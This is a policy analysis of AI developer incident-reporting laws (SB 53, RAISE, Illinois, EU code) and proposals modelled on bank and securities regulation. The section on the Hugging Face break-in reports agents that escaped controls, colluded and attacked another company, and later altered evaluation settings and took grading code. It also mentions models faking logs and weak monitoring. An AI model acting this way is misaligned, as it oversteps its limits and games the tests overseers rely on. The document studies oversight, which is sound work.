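Economic models can predict how a company would respond to a new rule, such as a reporting duty for AI developers, whereas statistical studies can only measure the effects of existing rules. These predictions depend on the company behaving as the model assumes. The standard model of self-reporting assumes that the company knows it has broken a rule and cares only about money.

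### When it pays to confess

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when a company will report its own violation. A company that reports pays *r* and is not examined. If it stays silent, the regulator examines it with probability *p*, always finds the violation and imposes a penalty *s*. Silence therefore costs *ps* on average, and the company reports if *r* ≤ *ps*. A company that dislikes risk would pay somewhat more than *ps* to avoid the uncertainty. If examiners instead miss a third of violations, the average cost of silence falls by a third.

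A regulator can give companies a discount for confessing without encouraging violations. If it sets the penalty for confessing, *r*, equal to the chance of being caught times the full penalty, *ps*, the expected penalty for breaking the rule stays the same, but officials no longer have to examine the companies that confess. A bigger discount would weaken deterrence by lowering the expected penalty. ARI's plan to rule out penalties for truthful disclosure alone is therefore safer when a developer reports what a model can do, which may break no rule, than when it admits skipping a required test.

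The model also implies that regulators should audit companies that report no violations most often. Suppose the maximum legal penalty is $100 million, and a company that admits the worst violation pays $10 million. To deter companies from understating their violations, Kaplow and Shavell's formula requires the regulator to audit 10% of those that claim a clean record, about 5% of those that admit a violation with a $5 million penalty, and none of those that admit the worst. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) also lets the chance of an audit depend on what each company reports, and extends the problem to a regulator with a fixed audit budget.

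### A developer with a valuable model

Suppose an AI developer has broken a safety rule while using a new model internally. The chance of detection is 10% and the fine is $1 million, the maximum under California's AI law. The expected fine for staying silent is then $100,000. If reporting the violation would delay the model's release at a cost of $20 million, a developer that cares only about money will keep quiet. The detection rate and the cost of delay are illustrative.

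At a 10% detection rate, the fine would have to reach $200 million to change the decision. Better detection alone could not change it, because even a developer certain to be caught would rather pay $1 million than lose $20 million.

This assumes that a developer caught hiding the violation pays the fine but still releases its model on time. If discovery would cause the same $20 million delay, the necessary fines are lower:

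| Chance of detection | Fine needed if discovery causes no delay | Fine needed if discovery causes the same delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $180 million |
| 50% | $40 million | $20 million |
| 90% | $22.2 million | $2.2 million |

In the second case, a $1 million fine would be enough only if the detection rate were about 95%. The regulator could also make reporting cheaper. If reporting didn't delay the model and the paperwork cost $50,000, the developer would report even at the original 10% detection rate. But the regulator sometimes wants the delay because the model is dangerous.

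A developer gains more by lying about a more valuable model. In *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria* (2026), the chance of detection must rise with that gain to keep reports truthful. The regulator should therefore permit less of the activity than it would if it could verify the facts at a fixed cost. A regulator that inspected every developer equally often would get the least reliable reports about the most valuable models.

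### What the calculation leaves out

Companies deal with the same regulator repeatedly. A bank that hides something this year may need approval for a merger next year, and officials who catch it lying will trust it less. That loss of trust adds to *s*, perhaps by far more than the fine does. An AI developer that needs no licence and only files a quarterly report has less to lose. Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage reporting, because both discovery and a leaked confession are embarrassing.

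People within a company also have different interests. A manager whose bonus depends on a launch may care little about a corporate fine but fear a personal ban. Angelucci and Han treat company and employee liability separately. They point out that schemes that reduce penalties for companies that confess often protect the employees involved as well, while schemes that let employees report independently of the company are rare.

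Whistleblowers could raise *p* considerably. If 50 employees know about a violation and each has an independent 2% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. In the example where discovery causes the same delay, that reduces the necessary fine from $180 million to about $11.5 million. But real employees influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. Somebody also has to act on what they report, and nobody acted on Matthew Lee's warning at Lehman.

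A regulator could pay for tips, but money seems to be only part of why people report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found just one case in which money might have been the only motive. Rewards can also attract false tips. If false tips lead to fines often enough, companies will expect to be fined whether or not they obey the rules, and will have less reason to obey them. The study still concludes that the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks.

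Some companies don't report because they don't know they have anything to report. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that does not realise a chemical it uses is regulated, and GSK had lost track of some of its own Avandia studies. A company may also choose not to find out. In *Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017), a bank can build several models of its risks and show the regulator only some of them. Closer monitoring reveals the hidden ones, but the bank responds by producing less information. A duty to report dangerous test results could similarly discourage an AI developer from running the tests, unless the law also required them.

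Reports can also benefit others much more than the company that makes them. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models institutions that share warnings about suspicious transactions. An institution that sends a warning faces investigations and reveals information to competitors, while everyone shares the benefit, so institutions understate their suspicions. The proposed remedy rewards early and accurate warnings with credit that institutions can exchange for lower penalties and other advantages. In one example, an institution earns 2.39 units of credit if it reports honestly and 2.357 if it understates its suspicions. That difference of about 1.4% would change behaviour only if the credit were very valuable.

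### Why publication can make banks less candid

*Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott 2008) bases its case for secrecy on the fact that supervisors depend on banks for some of their information. A bank that admits a problem has to deal with the supervisor's demands and, if the supervisor publishes what it learns, with frightened investors too. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski 2009) explains that the investors' reaction is a problem mainly when the bank is doing badly, which is when the supervisor most needs the truth.

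A bank reports a problem if it expects reporting to cost less than silence. Suppose the supervisor's demands would cost the bank $4 million, the market's reaction would cost another $10 million, and silence costs $5 million on average. The bank reports if the supervisor keeps the report secret, because it then loses only $4 million, but not if the report becomes public and the total rises to $14 million.

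Secrecy does not change the bank's decision if silence would cost it less than $4 million, because it would hide the problem anyway, or at least $14 million, because it would report the problem anyway. The AI developer facing the $20 million delay would hide its problem even if promised confidentiality, because the cost it fears comes from the regulator.

In Prescott's model, letting banks publish their own ratings has the same effect as official publication, because one bank after another would publish theirs until only the weakest stayed silent. *Bank transparency and market efficiency* (Beyer and Dautović, 2025) estimates that transparent banks pay 11.5% less for funding than opaque ones and that the safest banks save the most, so safe banks do have something to gain from disclosure.

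In reply, *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) points out that Prescott leaves out the benefits of publication, such as pressure from investors. If those benefits exist, the government should publish and impose larger penalties on banks that mislead their examiners. In the example above, silence would have to become 2.8 times as costly. That may be feasible for a healthy bank, but a bank close to failure cannot pay a large fine and has little left to lose.

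How much supervisors rely on candour also matters. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) explained 70% to 80% of the variation in American bank ratings using earlier ratings, financial data and market prices. The ratings departed further from these predictions when examiners had more private information. Publication might therefore put only a minority of what examiners know at risk, though the earlier ratings could themselves reflect what banks had told examiners in confidence.

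### Publishing the results of stress tests

US regulators keep examination ratings secret but publish the results of the stress tests they run on large banks. Goldstein and Sapra (2013), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, see two main benefits in publishing stress test results. Investors can refuse to give reckless banks cheap funding, and outsiders can check whether supervisors are ignoring bad news. They weigh these benefits against four drawbacks.

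The first concerns how banks insure one another against bad luck. Suppose a bank gets into serious trouble if its assets fall below $1 billion, and three banks have $1.3 billion, $1.1 billion and $0.8 billion. If nobody knows which is which, they can pool their risks and all stay above $1 billion, because the average is about $1.07 billion. But if the regulator identifies the weak bank, the others will exclude it.

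In a worse year the three banks might have $1.1 billion, $0.9 billion and $0.7 billion. Their average is too low for pooling to work. If the regulator identifies only the weakest bank, the other two can still pool their funds, because they average exactly $1 billion. In this model, secrecy is better in good times and partial disclosure is better in bad times.

The other three drawbacks come from how people react to published results. Managers may choose loans that look good quickly over ones that earn more in the long run. Depositors may overreact to a poor result and start a run because they worry about what other depositors will do. Investors may do less research if the government publishes the same facts, so supervisors would learn less from market prices.

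Goldstein and Sapra still favour publishing results because it makes the financial system more stable, but they prefer totals for the whole industry to results for individual banks. They say regulators who publish individual results should also publish details of each bank's risks and a credible plan for fixing any weakness.

Most of these costs would be smaller for AI developers, which do not take deposits or insure one another in this way. But Goldstein and Sapra largely ignore the loss of trade secrets, arguing that competitors gain what the company loses. That argument fails if competitors use the information to speed up dangerous research, as Charnock and colleagues fear.

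### Should a regulator reveal how it tests?

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, ask whether banks should know the formulas that regulators use in stress tests. Banks that know the formulas can buy assets whose risks the formulas understate, but banks that don't may avoid useful investments for fear of failing the test.

In an example from a 2020 draft by Leitner and Williams, a safe asset always pays $1. A risky one pays $2 in normal times but less than $1 in a crisis, which leaves the bank short of cash and also harms everyone else. The chance of a crisis is 10%, and the harm to others is $8.50. The bank expects to gain at least 80 cents by choosing the risky asset over the safe one, whatever it pays in a crisis, but society gains only if the risky asset pays at least 50 cents in a crisis. The bank knows what the asset would pay in a crisis, while the regulator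 has only a rough estimate.

If the regulator reveals an estimate high enough for the bank to pass the test, the bank invests even when it knows the asset is bad. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to guess. Suppose failing the test costs the bank $2. For an asset that pays 50 cents in a crisis, the bank will invest only if it thinks it has at least about a 70% chance of passing. Better assets are more likely to pass, so secrecy steers the bank towards them.

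Secrecy can also make the bank too cautious, but the regulator can correct that by making the test easier. In this model, secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the pass mark freely. Full disclosure can be better if the regulator must use one pass mark for very different banks, since an easy test encourages reckless banks and a hard one deters cautious ones. Sometimes the best policy is to tell a bank only when an asset scores very well, so that the bank takes silence as a warning.

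An AI developer that knew the exact questions in a safety test could train its model to pass without making it safer, which is a good reason to keep the questions secret. But a regulator could hardly relax its definition of a dangerous model to reassure one nervous company, so it might have to explain its general methods and thresholds instead.

US bank regulators are becoming more open. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed disclosing its stress-test models after business groups sued over their secrecy. The vote was six to one, with Michael Barr, the former vice chair for supervision, dissenting, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. Under the proposal, the Federal Reserve would publish full documentation by May 15 of each test year and respond to public comments on model changes, according to CLS Blue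 Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025).

### Secrecy that protects the regulator

Prescott's argument works best if supervisors use what they learn to protect the public. According to the theory of regulatory capture, they may serve the industry instead. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, a few companies lobby hard because they stand to gain or lose a lot from each decision, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. Secrecy makes capture easier because outsiders cannot see what the companies obtained.

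*Bank Stress Testing* (Schneider, Strahan and Yang, 2023) found that stress tests had mostly served the public interest, even though regulatory capture is plausible where the stakes are concentrated among the banks and the rules are complex and opaque. This is some evidence against assuming capture, but it is weaker evidence about secret supervision, because regulators publish stress-test results.

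Officials can also use secrecy to hide inaction, even when they are not favouring anyone. Acting on a report takes effort and causes conflict, while ignoring it hurts an official only if harm follows and someone traces that harm to the decision. The official therefore faces much the same calculation as the company, and secrecy lowers the chance of being caught.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) applies similar reasoning to Britain's health service. When a hospital trust records a concern as "unsubstantiated", outsiders cannot tell whether anyone investigated it. If the trust had to publish each outcome alongside what happened later, they could see when a dismissed warning was followed by confirmed harm. An AI regulator could similarly publish, after a delay, what it did about each serious report. Officials might respond by writing less down, so the rule would also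 have to require them to keep records.

Publishing the regulator's response while keeping the company's report secret could partly satisfy both sides. But if the regulator visibly stops a model's release, competitors and investors will guess that it found a problem. Participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general findings widely and reserving sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that disclose risks.

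The case for secrecy is strongest when the regulator needs the company's help to get information and reliably acts on what it learns. Publication is better when inspections and penalties would force the company to report anyway, or when officials would otherwise do nothing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) suggests that outsiders with more information about Silicon Valley Bank might have raised the alarm. They might also have started the run sooner. Even Prescott and Slivinski accept that publicity could force supervisors to act earlier, and suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails.

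In the model from *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), regulators do too little checking of their own when journalists can investigate AI developers accurately. If journalists lose little by being wrong, factual reporting collapses and developers take more risks. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models journalists who warn users about unsafe AI products so that users can refuse to adopt them. That pressure would be much weaker for an AI system that a developer uses only internally, because there are no customers to refuse it.

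## What AI developers report to governments so far

California has required confidential reports from AI developers since Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026 (date from Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. Most leading developers have also signed an EU code of practice under which they report serious incidents. The US has no federal reporting law, but the federal government reviews some models under a voluntary framework that it has not published.

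### Who reports, to whom and how fast

The three state laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, sets out two duties to report confidentially. Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents". Large developers must also send an internal-use summary, a periodic account of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

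A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
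|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
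| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Restricted by the AI Act's secrecy rules |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers send these urgent reports to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

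New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the reporting rules, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists the fines. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) puts the new office inside the department that supervises the state's banks, where staff have long experience with companies that mislead regulators. California and Illinois chose emergency agencies, which are better prepared for disasters than for continuous supervision.

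Illinois's governor signed the state's law on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have together created a national standard in practice, because developers operate everywhere.

California's fines apply only to large developers, and only the state attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents. The European maximum is much higher, at €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in turnover. That would be enough to change the decision in the earlier example of a company that hides a violation to avoid a $20 million delay, where California's $1 million fine was too small to do so.

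### What an internal-use summary has to contain

The state laws specify almost nothing about what the reports must contain. SB 53 requires "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". It doesn't require test results, a list of the models in use or the permissions they have. The FDA, by contrast, gets full data from the main toxicology studies before a drug trial starts.

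The provision refers to "any" assessment and does not itself require one. The duty to assess comes from the safety framework that each large developer must publish and follow, which has to describe how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use. A company with a vague framework has therefore committed itself to less detailed assessments than a company with a detailed one, and has less to summarise.

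Developers also have some control over when they report. The default is every three months, but a developer can specify another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the state in writing in California, or with the office's agreement in New York.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The NRC's accuracy rule is stricter, because an honest mistake can violate it.

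New York can fill some of these gaps without another law. Its office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including requirements to provide more information after an incident, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, checks whether the company has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and it may redact the report before sending it to the state, so the auditor could know more than the regulator.

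### When the clock starts

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but the law does not define discovery. New York gives developers 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test.

Suppose engineers find strong evidence on March 3 that a model has been faking its activity logs, and the company finishes investigating on March 24. In New York and Illinois, the report would be due on March 6. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 24, which would make the report due on April 8. The nuclear defect rules have the same weakness, which New York and Illinois have largely avoided.

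The first report can be very short. On all three states' reporting forms, developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and say whether internal use was involved. They may amend the report later but do not have to.

The EU code requires more follow-up, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for developers' staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A company must file its first report within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Much like the NRC's written event reports, these reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and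 the corrective measures, but officials will read them rather than other companies' engineers.

### What the public knows about the filings

Very little is public about what California has received. Its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The law does not require the report to cover internal-use summaries, so the number of companies that filed one could stay secret.

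California officials may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor and other government agencies. CalMatters (2025), a news organisation, notes that legislators may get redacted versions. The provision that allows this sharing does not mention the internal-use summaries, whereas New York's expressly lets its office share both the reports and the summaries with other government bodies.

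Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders cannot judge whether they are candid, arrive on time or match the company's public statements, or whether anyone in the state government acts on them. An employee could compare a summary with the public statements, and SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That seems right about the law as passed, since officials who receive a reassuring two-page summary have no examiners to send to check it.

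In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long review of the law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's basic approach, which is to let companies design their own safety practices while governments gather evidence and check the companies' claims. They think California still has to strengthen independent assessment, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and work out how to sort the incident information it receives. Their review is better evidence about the law's design than about its results. Some contributors have since moved to the state office that receives the reports, to Anthropic and to OpenAI, so the group is well informed but not entirely independent.

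### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these rules because it was real and serious and involved a developer's own use of its models. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation when its agents bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

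SB 53 was in force, but it is not clear that it required a report. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

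The break-in is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage close to $1 billion, so the case for requiring a report depends on deception. OpenAI could argue that agents which get past a control have not necessarily deceived anyone, and that the law excludes behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit such deception. But a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer, and a coordinated attack on another company is fairly good evidence of increased risk. OpenAI probably had to report, though a competent lawyer could defend the opposite view. Britain's open-ended duty to inform would have left little room for this dispute.

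Few other duties fit the case well:

| Rule | Would it have required a report from OpenAI? |
|---|---|
| New York and Illinois laws | Not yet in force, and they define an incident in the same way |
| EU code | Possibly within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach; but the AI Act's definition leaves out models used for research before they reach the market |
| US securities rules | No, because they apply to public companies, which have four business days after deciding that a cyber incident is material to investors |
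| State data-breach laws | Only if certain kinds of personal information were exposed |

Merken and Scarcella (2026) conclude in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a US company may have no clear duty to tell the public when it discovers alarming behaviour in testing. They add that Anthropic has reported some of its Claude models hacking into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

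Hugging Face, the company attacked, announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its role days later. If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on July 16, its report would have been due in Brussels by July 21 and in Sacramento by July 31. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 19. The public therefore heard about the attack before any of these deadlines, because Hugging Face had noticed it and chose to disclose it. If OpenAI did file a report in California, the public has no right to see it, so outsiders cannot establish when state officials learned what OpenAI knew.

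The trouble continued after the announcement. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. This incident harmed no outside company that could have announced it, so it better illustrates the purpose of an internal reporting duty.

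California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Two days later, the state recommended changes to its law. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state also wants transparency about automated AI research and the authority to cap AI systems that design their own successors. These are still only recommendations, but they suggest that California officials consider the current reporting duties too narrow.

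### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has let an outside reader see material it left out of a public report. In July 2026 it claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. METR examined the claim and published its assessment in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

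METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

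Because the public version left out the examples, someone who read only that version would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since descriptions of gaps in a monitoring system could help someone exploit those gaps. This is one review of one report, and it required Anthropic's cooperation, but it shows how a company can keep sensitive details private while an independent reader tells the public what they imply. California's officials have no comparable duty to publish an opinion on the summaries they read.

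### The unpublished federal framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under a voluntary framework that supports the order, companies give the government early access to their frontier models for review before wide release. In its blueprint, ARI claims that the arrangement is less voluntary than the name implies, because the administration regularly prevents releases based on criteria it has not specified.

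Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. The signatories included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret for national security or commercial reasons, but argued that the public should know the standards, requirements and structure of a process that could restrict access to important technology. They also worried that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and make regulatory capture easier. They added that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law.

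The objection is strong because the government is keeping the rules secret as well as the reports. Bank examiners' letters are confidential, but the regulations that govern them are public, as are the requirements for an investigational drug application. There is a good case for hiding the exact questions in a safety test from the developers who have to pass it, but this secrecy lets those developers see the procedure and hides it from everyone else.

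The arrangement may still change. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that a task force under Jay Clayton, a former SEC chairman, was shaping the government's relationship with developers in October.

### ARI's blueprint for reports on automated research

ARI's blueprint would replace this with a federal law. It would cover developers that have passed the state laws' computing threshold and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A spending test can cover a well-funded company that has no product to sell yet, which California's revenue test for large developers would exclude.

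ARI would apply the timetable of securities law to reports on the automation of AI research. Listed American companies file a financial report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the year, and usually have four business days to announce a major event on Form 8-K. Congress would fix four broad categories of disclosure, and the regulator would set the detailed measurements and could update them as research methods change.

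Companies could add their own estimates to the auditable figures in each filing, for example of how many hours of a researcher's work the AI had done, but only as a supplement. They would also have to report on whether human oversight was meaningful:

- whether people can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research
- whether the volume and speed of the output leave time for real assessment
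- whether supervisors have the information and resources to verify safety
- whether the review rules keep people in control of decisions

Suppose that AI agents make 10,000 changes to a developer's code in one quarter and staff review 4,000 of them. In the next quarter the agents make 50,000 changes and staff review 5,000. Staff are reviewing more changes, but the share they review has fallen from 40% to 10%. That share also does not measure how thorough the reviews are. A reviewer who gets through 200 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, which is why the blueprint covers review time as well as sampling rates.

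A company would have to make the four-day filing after a "material" change in automation. Securities lawyers define "material" as what would matter to a reasonable investor, but AI research has no equivalent test yet. The regulator could instead set a threshold, such as a rise of ten percentage points in autonomous computing since the last filing. A company might keep the rise to nine points to avoid filing, but its next quarterly report would still show the increase.

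Securities filings work because investors read them, compare them with other evidence and sue over falsehoods. ARI's blueprint leaves out this scrutiny. Its filings would be mostly confidential, so it depends on its other main borrowing, the team of examiners modelled on those of the Federal Reserve. They could examine a developer's internal records if a filing looked suspicious. Without them, the plan would be a more detailed version of California's summaries.

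The government may not be able to recruit enough examiners. ARI expects it to keep the necessary expertise but doubts that it could continuously examine every developer as their number grows. Accredited private firms could eventually take over some of the work, under supervision modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator controls, and no firm could depend too heavily on one client. In the final phase, each developer would choose one firm for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. The assigned firm looks like the most valuable of these safeguards, because Lehman's auditors did not pursue a warning about their own client.

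The blueprint relies on exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act to protect trade secrets, but a specific secrecy provision would be safer than the act's Exemption 4. The blueprint also protects developers that correct their own errors in good faith. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Other proposals for what to report

Two of the measures suggested by Chan and colleagues would add to ARI's quarterly filings. The first is the split of research spending between capital and staff. It could reveal automation that a company misses when it classifies its own work as "autonomous" or not, although an expensive new data centre would also raise the capital share. The second is reports of AI systems subverting the research process, which would cover events like those of July 19 at OpenAI. ARI would instead handle safety incidents through a separate duty to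 report them promptly.

Charnock and colleagues focus more on what models do inside the company, including models already on sale. Their approach would help a regulator find a risky deployment even if overall automation had barely changed. ARI's figures would better show whether research was speeding up across the industry. California's summaries could include both kinds of information, but the law requires neither.

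## Where the comparisons hold and where they fail for AI

ARI's blueprint models its examiners on those in banking and its deadlines on those in securities law. This makes sense only if AI developers resemble the older industries in the ways that made those rules work.

### The case for borrowing

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills makes the main argument for treating AI developers like banks. Officials don't yet know which AI risks will turn out to be serious, and the companies know much more than officials do, so detailed rules written now could easily aim at the wrong things. Supervisors with access to internal documents, staff and meetings could begin by learning, and by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a deployment or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also hear about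 unannounced models and how developers use AI in their own work.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that giving officials such supervisory powers is justified only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal outweighs the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the hardest to be confident about, since Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had most of the powers he describes and the bank still failed.

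The small number of frontier developers helps his case. A permanent team of examiners is expensive, so it makes sense only where a few companies could do a great deal of harm. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank groups. Teams of that size at five AI developers would require 75 to 100 people. That is affordable, provided the government can also recruit them.

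Drug regulation made companies learn more about their own products, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Many of the drug and AI experts the institute brought together were impressed by this, though they concluded that AI does not need an FDA, at least "in that exact form". Early drugs were about as opaque as AI models are now, and scientists came to understand many of them because companies had to do the research to win approval. A duty to report on automated research could likewise make AI developers measure things they would otherwise ignore.

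The institute thinks FDA-style testing suits a finished application better than a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all of the model's uses in advance. It suggests financial regulation as a better guide for general-purpose models. Internal research falls between these two cases, since the model is general-purpose but the developer knows what it is using the model for.

Stix and colleagues found that safety-critical industries commonly assess risks before use, share safety information with selected recipients and limit who may handle dangerous materials. They advise AI developers to write a system card before internal deployment and share it with the relevant government agencies, and suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return. This voluntary arrangement might produce information sooner than a law would, but a company could abandon it as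 soon as it had information it wanted to conceal.

Some regulators outside banking, nuclear power and drugs are also sensible comparisons. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored US federal agencies on five measures, including the share of staff with doctorates and the fines they had imposed on large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. The NRC and the FDA were also in the top 5%. Some of the scores come from counting words in regulations, so they indicate how intensively an agency regulates but not whether it succeeds.

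### What the sceptics fear

The AI Now Institute quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an "FDA for algorithms" part of "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". They object to licences, mandatory audits and impact statements, and fear that the United States would lose its lead in computing. The institute favours much stronger regulation, but concedes that the FDA is a clear example of regulatory hurdles that hinder competition. It also expects start-ups to be more nervous than large companies about handing over information on unfinished products.

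Delay is a much stronger objection to approval than to reporting, because a developer that only has to report can keep working while officials read. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system based mainly on aircraft certification, in which a developer would need permission before training a large model and again before deploying it. The report cites American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths from 2010 to the time of writing despite more than ten million flights a year. But it also lists the burden on innovation among its five main challenges.

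A reporting law would help entrench the largest AI developers, but the effect would be modest if the law covered only large developers. Suppose reporting costs every company it covers $5 million a year. That is 5% of training costs for a company that just meets ARI's $100 million spending threshold, and 0.05% for one that spends $10 billion. This puts the smaller company at a disadvantage, but its lack of computing power is probably a much larger one. A company below the threshold would pay nothing.

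The sceptics have a stronger case about regulators' discretion. Wills himself lists officials who use their powers too vigorously, regulations that leave companies unsure how to comply, and a mandate that expands over time. Those problems could arise even if each report cost companies little.

### One change under five sets of rules

Suppose an AI developer uses AI agents to write code for training its new models. On March 1, 2027, it adds 20% of the agents' code to the shared version without human review. By March 22, the share is 40%. Nobody decided on this increase, which happened because the agents wrote more code than staff could read and a tool automatically approved changes that passed certain tests. An engineer notices that day and writes a memo. As far as anyone knows, no harm has resulted.

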